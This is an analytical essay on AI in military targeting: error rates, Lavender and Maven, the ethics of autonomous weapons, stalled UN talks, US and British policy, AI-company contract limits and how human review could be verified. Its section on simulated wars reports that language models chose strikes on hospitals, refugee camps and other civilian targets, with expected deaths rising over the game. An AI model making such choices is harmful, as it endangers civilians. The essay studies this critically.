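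Lucas Kunce, a US Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, has described mistakes that better tools might have prevented. According to Thorne, Kunce's team killed a civilian who seemed to be throwing a grenade but was holding a shoe. Another time, one of his Marines shot and killed a young girl in a car that the unit had mistaken for a car bomb. In Kabul in 2021, American forces mistook an aid worker for a bomber and killed ten people in a strike. Renic and Schwarz cite a study by Larry Lewis which found that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, so better identification could have prevented up to that share.

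Critics often say that machines lack the judgement and compassion of a soldier. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that these critics imagine an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger. Real soldiers are tired, biased and afraid, and decades of psychological research suggest that people judge worst in dangerous and uncertain situations. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do.

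Heller also argues that the law often requires less insight than critics assume. To attack a soldier in uniform, an attacker has to recognise the uniform but doesn't have to judge the soldier's intentions. Heller cites a Chinese company's program that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with almost 95 percent accuracy, about as well as people do. That is much easier than recognising a muddy figure in a trench, but image recognition has improved since then, and this part of Heller's case will probably get stronger.

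Decision-support software can also help by checking more evidence than a person could. In the ideal process RUSI describes, separate programs would analyse voices, faces, vehicles and radio signals, and each would attach a confidence level to its results. Analysts would look for confirmation from other kinds of intelligence. Planners could quickly compare the likely civilian harm from different bombs and locations, then cancel the strike if the harm was too great.

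But people's emotions can still affect how this software selects targets. B., the Israeli officer who valued Lavender's lack of emotion, also said that officers lowered its threshold for marking people as targets when superiors demanded more of them. The software then applied the lower threshold, which officers had set under pressure, to the whole population of Gaza.

### The need for speed

Armed forces want AI largely because it is fast. According to Renic and Schwarz, autonomous weapons can cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from minutes to seconds. They quote the American general John Murray, who asked whether a person could choose which drones in a swarm to engage, and whether a human in the loop was necessary. If 100 attack drones arrive within two minutes, a single operator has an average of 1.2 seconds to decide about each.

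Supporters also fear falling behind. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google withdrew. Thorne reports that some critics found the protest naive, because less ethical rivals would still benefit from Google's AI research. Peter Thiel, a founder of Palantir, criticised Google for leaving Maven while working on AI with Chinese companies. Thiel was not a neutral observer, since Palantir went on to build the Maven Smart System.

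The argument from speed is convincing for defence against a swarm, where a delay can be fatal and the targets are uncrewed. It is much weaker for an air campaign against fixed sites, such as the one in Minab, when the attacker chooses when the war starts. An enemy's ability to select 1,000 targets a day is a reason to build shelters and interceptors, but it doesn't show that selecting 1,000 targets in return would protect anybody. If both sides speed up, neither may gain an advantage, and both will have less time to check their targets.

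### When a drone may be the lawful choice

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the law can *oblige* a commander to use an autonomous weapon. In Wood's example, an enemy command centre in a city contains officers and between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. The target is so valuable that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate.

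The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the commander expects it to kill three to five civilians. Since the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm where feasible, Wood concludes that the commander must use the drone, unless the army needs it for a more important mission.

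One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, whereas the drone aims at them. Wood answers that the duty of distinction governs attacks, not weapons. In both cases the commander is attacking a command centre and knows that some civilians will die. A bomb can't distinguish cleaners from officers at all, so it would be odd to prohibit the drone for doing so imperfectly.

This is a good argument if the commander knows how often the drone makes mistakes and would otherwise have dropped the bomb. Armed forces rarely publish such error rates and may not have them for a new weapon. Wood accepts that there may be fewer missions in which a less predictable system can lawfully be used, and that a weapon without limits on time and area could endanger a large region. If fighters wear no uniforms and it is unclear who is a civilian, Wood thinks a cautious system should treat people as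 civilians until there is conclusive evidence that they are taking part in the fighting, which is a far stricter standard than attacking a man at home because of his suspect score.

The drone can also make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful. If 30 civilians were in the building, the bomb would kill more than the 20 allowed, so the commander could not use it. A drone that killed half of them would kill 15, which is within the limit. In Wood's original case the drone saves a few civilians, but here 15 die who would have lived if the bomb had been the army's only option.

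### Errors per strike and errors in total

A more accurate army can still attack more civilians by mistake if it attacks more often:

wrongful strikes = number of strikes × error rate

| Method | Strikes | Error rate | Wrongful strikes | Strikes on real fighters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow review by hand | 100 | 10 percent | 10 | 90 |
| Fast review with software | 1,000 | 3 percent | 30 | 970 |
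| Software, with the original number of fighters | 93 | 3 percent | about 3 | about 90 |

In these invented figures, the software is much more accurate, but the army in the second row makes three times as many wrongful strikes because it carries out ten times as many strikes overall. At that volume, the error rate would have to fall below 1 percent to reduce the number of wrongful strikes.

Whether accuracy saves civilians therefore depends on what determines the number of strikes. If an army needs to stop 90 particular fighters, better software reduces the wrongful strikes from ten to three. If the army attacks everyone on its list, making lists faster can easily cancel out that gain. Striking 970 fighters instead of 90 might save lives by ending the war sooner if the additional fighters matter, but most of the people Lavender marked were junior.

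Bystanders add even more to the death toll. If each strike also kills two of them, 200 die under the slow method and 2,000 under the fast one. The additional 1,800 deaths come from the larger number of strikes, not from the error rate, because most of these bystanders were near a correctly identified fighter.

### Does faster targeting lead to more strikes?

RUSI concludes that Israel has used AI to "expand and expedite" its targeting rather than refine it. This is a commentator's judgement from public reports, but other evidence supports it. According to Kochavi, the army produced targets much faster once it used AI, and early in the war the chief of staff reportedly told Netanyahu that the army had too few approved targets. If a shortage of approved targets was limiting the bombing, software that produced them faster would have removed that limit.

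In those weeks, Israel also loosened its rules on whom to attack and how many civilians to risk. These decisions would have increased the number of strikes even without AI, though probably by less, because officers working by hand could not have listed so many people. Most plausibly, leaders wanted more strikes and the software made them possible. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Renic and Schwarz argue that a convenient method of killing invites overuse. As evidence, they quote Barack Obama on the American drone programme, which predated AI targeting. He later said that its machinery "started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone involved that it was not target practice.

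A team can use the time that software saves to prepare more target files or to examine each one more carefully. With 400 working hours, it can prepare 100 files if each takes four hours. If software cuts the work to one hour per file, the team can prepare 400 files, or it can prepare the same 100 and spend the other three hours on each looking for reasons not to strike. According to RUSI, as the Israeli army used up its list of prepared targets, it apparently relied more on strikes against targets found at short notice, which left less time to estimate civilian deaths.

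A fair comparison would need teams working with and without the software under the same rules, on the same cases, with the same definition of a fighter. An army could test this safely in an exercise by giving 40 teams files on people whose status it already knows, letting half the teams use the software, and letting each team decide how many strikes to approve. The organisers would count the errors per approval and in total. Fixing the number of approvals beforehand would hide whether the software leads teams to approve more strikes, which is the effect critics worry about. Bloomberg's 2024 figures compare only how well Maven and human analysts recognise objects, not how many strikes follow.

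In a real war, investigators would also have to count bystanders and ask what the army would have done without the software. It might not have attacked, or it might have used artillery or sent in troops, which can kill more civilians than an air strike.

A related worry is that democracies may go to war more readily if they expect to lose fewer soldiers and kill fewer civilians. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but replies that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect, so it is really an objection to modern warfare. That is true, but a government deciding whether to buy a new weapon still has to consider whether the weapon might make war more likely.

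### Language models in simulated wars

Military planners have also begun to use language models. The American project Thunderforge, for example, is meant to draft operational plans and orders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets three language models would choose in a simulated air war.

Each simulation had six invented countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to bombing. Fifteen of the actions were strikes. Five of these hit military targets, such as an airbase, and five hit places with both military and civilian uses, such as a port or power station. The other five hit what Drinkall classed as civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran 30 simulations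 with each model, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's LLaMA-3.1 | 67 percent | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | About a third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Google's Gemini-2.5 | 17 percent | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns can make 252 choices. A program choosing at random would have picked about 42 civilian strikes, so the models mostly avoided them. But no army would keep an officer who deliberately attacked a hospital once in every 252 decisions. The dual-use strikes are harder to judge, since attacking a port or a railway station can be lawful.

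The choices also became more harmful as the simulated war went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on three real attacks of that kind. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region where the war was set made little difference to how often the models chose civilian targets.

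Drinkall acknowledges that listing so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. No people played the same game, so the results can't show whether officers would have chosen better. The models were also ordinary commercial versions, not ones adapted for military use.

All three companies have since released much more capable models, so the 2025 rates should not be taken as estimates for the newer models. An armed force could repeat the test on the exact version it plans to use, with officers playing the same scenarios for comparison. It should also vary the list of actions. Drinkall mentions a different test, in which Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful orders and recorded whether they refused. A model could pass that test and still pick the hospital from a list of options without being ordered to.

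### Would an accurate machine still wrong its victims?

Some objections would remain even if the software made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that the decision to kill is so grave that a human being should make it afresh each time. He said a machine, "bloodless and without morality or mortality", could not do that decision justice even if it were more accurate than a person. He added that victims facing only a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. Others say that such weapons treat human beings as data points.

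Heller replies first that the people who program and launch the machine decide what kinds of target it will attack, and the machine only carries out their instructions. Heller also argues that using an autonomous drone shows victims no less respect than using a shell or a mine, because armies have long killed people without considering them individually. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet does not know who is below. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range, and artillery crews shell an area without aiming at anyone in particular.

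Soldiers also don't always reflect on the lives they take. In a firefight, most are trying to survive. Heller quotes a drone pilot who compared killing people to "squashing an ant". Someone under fire usually can't tell whether a person or a program selected them as a target, and may not care. Heller suggests that being killed by a person who could have shown mercy might be worse than being killed by a program.

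These replies show that autonomous weapons are not unique, but the older practices may have been unacceptable too. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, which also kill whoever matches a crude description, though mainly because mines go on killing civilians after a war.

Renic and Schwarz offer a better answer to the comparison with shells. They concede that an autonomous drone and a piloted one may do the same thing to a body, but argue that the indignity lies in how the attacker selects the target. A shell can't weigh anyone's moral worth either, but an observer may have watched the people it will hit and considered whether to fire. Formal approval alone doesn't meet this standard. B.'s 20-second check would fail it, and so would many artillery barrages.

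Heller admits that nobody can refute the dignity objection, because people either accept its premises or reject them, but they can still disagree about how much it should count. Heller quotes the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who object that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons but think that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override this concern. Amoroso and colleagues, by contrast, hold that no improvement in performance could override human dignity. If the choice were between those two death tolls, the extra 9,000 deaths would be very hard to justify to the victims' families. No evidence from a war has yet shown a reduction on that scale.

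### Does systematic killing erode restraint?

Arkin treats emotion as the main danger. Renic and Schwarz respond that some of the worst killing in history was calm and organised. They fear that autonomous weapons will replace crimes committed by individuals in anger with systematic, dispassionate ones.

They explain how this can happen with three processes described by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. *Authorisation* means someone with authority approves the violence, so subordinates no longer feel they have to judge it. *Routinisation* divides the work into small technical tasks, which leaves few moments for doubt. *Dehumanisation* turns the victims into a category to which ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply.

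Targeting software could encourage all three. An analyst may defer to a score as they would to a superior, spend the day clearing a queue, and know the people in it mainly as numbers. An intelligence source quoted by Renic and Schwarz said that in the American drone programme a hunted man became "just a 'selector' to an analyst".

Renic and Schwarz's main example from a modern war is Vietnam. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, tried to manage the war with statistics, and the military measured progress by counting enemy dead. Soldiers therefore had an incentive to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes could look like one. They also discuss colonial wars and the Nazi camps, but explicitly deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

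The example shows that an army can kill systematically without AI, and suggests that what an organisation rewards may matter more than its technology. A targeting cell praised for the number of targets it produces will probably use software to produce more. If commanders instead rewarded analysts for finding targets listed by mistake, the same software could help them do so.

Routines can also restrain soldiers. A no-strike list or a required second source protects people because it does not depend on an officer's mood. Renic and Schwarz accept that the rules of war are themselves a system, but they object to an "intensified" form of it, in which classifying people and killing them efficiently become the overriding aims. They also want those who use force to be able to recognise when to stop, which a machine cannot do.

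There is limited evidence that AI has this effect on people. B. said that officers' checks of Lavender shrank over time, as one would expect from routinisation. Heller maintains that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good. This would be difficult to settle by counting cases, because soldiers who decide not to shoot rarely leave a record.

### What people in nine countries accept

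Most people are less opposed to military AI than the campaigns against "killer robots" might suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, Taiwan and China. The polling company Ipsos carried out the survey in January 2026, the month before the war on Iran began.

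Respondents rated six uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three did not directly involve killing: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

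People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous system lowest, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described a defensive weapon used against enemy units on a battlefield, which may have made the system sound more acceptable than some real ones. People would probably have given a lower rating to a drone that searches a town for suspects.

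Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for military AI. Each additional point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions barely predicted overall support, but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous weapon.

In one survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly *more* supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may fear what other countries will do with it and want their own armed forces to have it too. The survey can't test this explanation, and it did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have had more reason to think about AI weapons.

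Of the three lethal uses, respondents were most comfortable with software that identifies targets for future air strikes. The question did not mention how often such software is wrong, how long anyone spends checking its suggestions, or how many strikes might follow.

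## Attempts to require human control

Most proposed rules cover weapons that select their own targets, but people formally approved the strikes that caused the best-documented civilian deaths in Gaza and Minab. A rule can therefore strictly limit drones that search for trucks without affecting strikes approved after a 20-second check of a name or based on an old database entry for a school.

### The expert group's report

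Diplomats held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before setting up the expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's latest mandate ran for three years and included 30 days of formal meetings. Its Chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the results to a United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026. The report characterizes autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, and requires "control and human judgement". It also lists measures on responsibility and measures to reduce risks at each stage from design to use. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

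That requirement would help with the drone searching villages for a rocket truck, because a commander who doesn't know how often the drone mistakes farm lorries for launchers can hardly claim to understand its effects. But the report is not binding, and Türkiye told the United Nations meeting of 4 September that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

In the final 15 hours of talks, American and Russian diplomats weakened the draft by removing a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that they also had the group delete a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

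The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that a clause on ethical considerations was also removed. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations.

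The clause on human review was the most likely of the deleted clauses to cover decision-support software. Read literally, it would also have banned drones that search for their own targets, since nobody sees the target before such a drone attacks. This may be why two governments that want such weapons opposed the clause. But unless it also set a standard for the review, a 20-second check of each name Lavender produced might have satisfied it.

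### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The group asked the convention's Review Conference to endorse its report and to decide by consensus what should happen next. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had already called on states to complete the group's work with a view to future negotiations. JURIST reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol when the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

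Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* midway through the week. JURIST describes the 98 more weakly, as states that support negotiating such an instrument or are open to it. Treaty supporters still clearly had a majority, but they needed all 128 parties to the convention to agree, and Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed over the week. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but reports specific changes in wording, and the conference president confirmed the last change of verb.

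| Time | Proposed task |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 (a dozen states wanted it within a year) |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" proposed instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
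| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were gone by 3:30. Delegates told one another in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

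Russia publicly argued at the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. According to JURIST, Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions.

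The argument from existing law has some merit. An officer who sends a drone to attack whatever it finds in a crowded market already breaks the law, so no new treaty is needed to prohibit this. But existing law does not set a maximum search area or specify what a reviewer must look at, and armed forces disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. A protocol could settle some of these questions.

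Other large powers did not push as hard in either direction. At the preparatory meeting, China supported the continuous development of rules and asked for a mandate everyone could accept. Britain wanted to build on the report and preserve consensus, and did not call for a treaty in its statement.

The group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting the instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The New Indian Express reports that the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate. Switzerland called the decision a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

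The change of verb probably matters less than the veto, because a group told to "elaborate" an instrument can still write a treaty if everybody agrees, and one told to "negotiate" can fail for years. Losing the words "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" hurt treaty supporters more, because they can no longer remind a reluctant government that it agreed to either.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules will have to pursue them outside this convention. States did this in 1997, when those dissatisfied with its rules on landmines agreed on a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set a clear standard within a few years, but the governments building many of the weapons would probably stay out. Russia has already said that discussing the subject in another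 forum would be counterproductive.

Neither route is likely to cover software such as Lavender or Maven, because the talks concern weapons that attack without an operator's intervention. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align these talks with broader discussions of military AI. Some of those discussions take place at the REAIM summits, which produce non-binding documents. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the 2024 Seoul document, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the next summit, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed.

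### The Red Cross proposal

In August 2026, the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross renewed an appeal they first made in 2023. They asked for bans on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on others, as Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reports.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants states to ban those designed or used to target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC's August 2026 working paper recommends restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC has also long asked for limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and for them to be used only where civilians are absent and under the supervision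 of people who can intervene in time.

Applied to weapons that exist or that developers could readily build, the proposal would have roughly these results:

| Weapon or software | Probable result |
| --- | --- |
| Phalanx gun firing at missiles near a warship | Allowed, with supervision |
| Harpy diving on an air-defence radar | Allowed away from civilians |
| Drone searching inhabited villages for a rocket truck | Not allowed there, though the truck is a military object |
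| Drone picking a target at a petrol station | Not allowed, because a petrol station is not military by nature |
| Machine gun firing automatically at anyone it recognises as a soldier | Banned |
| Lavender | Not covered, because a person approves each attack |

The petrol station is the least certain case, because the operators of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia had arguably determined the target themselves. But the restriction on targets would be easy to evade if naming a building counted as determining the target.

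The proposed ban on targeting people would mean that machines would not have to make the hardest judgements, such as whether someone is surrendering, at least for people on foot.

The ban would also prevent some lawful attacks. In Wood's example of the command centre, the small armed drone would be illegal, but the army could still use the deadlier bomb if the expected deaths were not excessive. Whether the ban would reduce civilian deaths overall depends on how often such cases arise compared with cases of mistaken identity, which nobody has measured. Ukraine might also object to giving up weapons that Russia would keep.

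After Geneva, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on its law blog, called on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The United States has had its own rules since 2012, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The directive, last revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon treats "appropriate" as flexible and does not require a person to approve each target, so an officer's decision to launch a drone that searches for targets within set limits could be enough.

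Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The military must show through realistic tests that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Officials also need a legal review.

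These are sensible questions for the drone in the villages. A reviewer who learned that it mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher could limit its use to fifteen minutes, or to uninhabited areas. But supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks don't need the senior approvals, and the deputy defence secretary can waive those approvals for urgent military need. The reviews are not normally public, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

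The directive barely addresses decision support. It covers weapon systems, and it allows a *semi-autonomous* weapon to find, identify and rank possible targets as long as an operator selects them. Maven can therefore propose a thousand targets without triggering the two approvals, and so could a program that scored people as suspects. The Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab flew to coordinates that people had approved, and the directive's special review would not have required anyone to compare an old picture of the building with a new one. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover decision-support software, but they call for qualities such as traceability and reliability and set no limit on the age of the data.

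In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive, according to Tan's summary of the Post's reporting. The government had published no new version by late September. Several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble the clauses that American diplomats had removed in Geneva that month. This suggests, but does not prove, that the administration did not want to commit internationally to rules it was rewriting.

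The content of the revision is disputed. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and points out that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement matters in practice because the definition determines which projects go through the senior review.

The review may soon involve much more work. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 2 October and that an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it. A command that wants many drones quickly will have good reason to ask for more waivers or lighter approvals.

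### British plans and a promise by Trump and Xi

British policy since 2022 has opposed weapons that operate without meaningful and "context-appropriate" human involvement. The wording is close to the American phrase and equally open to interpretation. But Britain's most ambitious project in this field is a network, the "digital targeting web" that the government promised in its 2025 defence review to deliver by 2027. It would connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that, for example, a satellite could find a target and a drone or aircraft could attack it.

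The policy on autonomous weapons hardly restricts this network as long as an officer chooses each target. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules for all AI call for a risk assessment of each system and named people responsible for it. These rules could apply to the software that produces a target list, but a risk assessment before deployment would not show how long an officer later spends on each name.

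In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the British group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under the plans, and criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry cannot show that faster targeting has made its strikes more accurate.

The broadest promise of 2026 appears to cover both weapons and software. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is not specifically about war.

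In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included the statement in its written summary of their meeting. The commitment was not binding, but people could quote its wording and argue about what it covered.

"Involved" is also a very low standard. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was involved, and so were the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the attack on Minab. Even a drone that selects its own targets has a human involved if a person launched it.

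### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI to armies can also set limits in their contracts. Anthropic barred the US military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The limit on weapons was based more on the state of the technology than on a principle against machines that kill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day matter for national defence.

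The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. It argues that Congress, the courts and military regulations determine what the armed forces may do, and that within those limits an elected government should decide how to use a tool it has bought. Commanders can't depend on a supplier who might object in the middle of a war, and nobody voted for the supplier's managers. Most arms manufacturers do not tell an air force which lawful targets it may bomb.

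This is a serious argument, but "lawful" rules out very little here. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite on its own. A company may also decline to sell a product for a use where it expects the product to fail, and the government can then buy from someone else.

When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, Hegseth ordered the department to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label the Pentagon had never before given to an American company. According to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, the decision led other government contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The military kept using Claude during a six-month phase-out, including in the war on Iran.

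Anthropic sued in March 2026. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to use Claude. The courts in this case can therefore decide how a government may punish a supplier for such limits, but not whether the limits will apply to the government's weapons.

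OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February and published part of it. The published terms allow all lawful purposes. They bar using OpenAI's systems to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so loosening those rules later would not weaken it. But the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause may add little to what the Pentagon had already accepted. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly agreed to all lawful uses as well.

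OpenAI also says that its models run only in the cloud, which would make them hard to use on a drone that has no data link. This restriction is a more tangible barrier than the wording, but a model in a data centre can still help write a target list.

None of these terms would have protected the school in Minab. Anthropic's limits were in force when the war on Iran began, and they allowed Claude to summarise files and help rank targets as long as people made the decision. To address this work, a limit would have to cover how customers review the output, for instance by requiring Claude to show the date of every source and to refuse to rank a building without a recent picture. Companies could add source dates to a product fairly easily, but the Pentagon would probably resist the refusal requirement.

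### How anyone could check

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a warship, but an autonomous drone may look the same as a piloted one, and its owner can add or remove the human approval step with a software update. Treaty inspectors could not count on having an unencrypted computer to examine, as investigators in Zaporizhzhia did.

Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control, which would leave inspectors without a common test even if they had full access. They are unlikely to get it. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Many governments would presumably take the same position, because an enemy who knew how a drone identifies targets could disguise its vehicles.

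The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. After each attack, the armed force would compute a short digital fingerprint of its records, including video and the operator's commands, and deposit it with an outside body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the records' contents. If a suspicious attack later led to an inquiry, the force would hand over the records, and investigators would compute the fingerprint again. If the records had been changed, the new fingerprint would not match the deposited one.

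This would stop an army from inventing an operator's approval months later. It would not detect records that were false from the start. A drone that works without a radio link may be destroyed along with its data, but the army would still have a sealed record of the orders given before launch, which should show the permitted targets, area and duration.

Decision-support software may be easier to inspect than a drone because it runs on computers that survive the strike. If a log showed that an officer had approved 90 targets in half an hour, rejected none and opened no files, an inspector could tell that the officer had not examined the evidence, even without the software's source code or the targets' names. For a strike on a building, the log could also show whether anyone had opened a recent picture of it.

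Domestic inspectors with security clearances, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, could already check how officers review targets if the armed forces logged each review and gave inspectors access. They could publish totals, such as the median time per review and the share of targets that reviewers rejected, without revealing any targets. Officers could learn to leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, so inspectors would also need to test them with planted errors.
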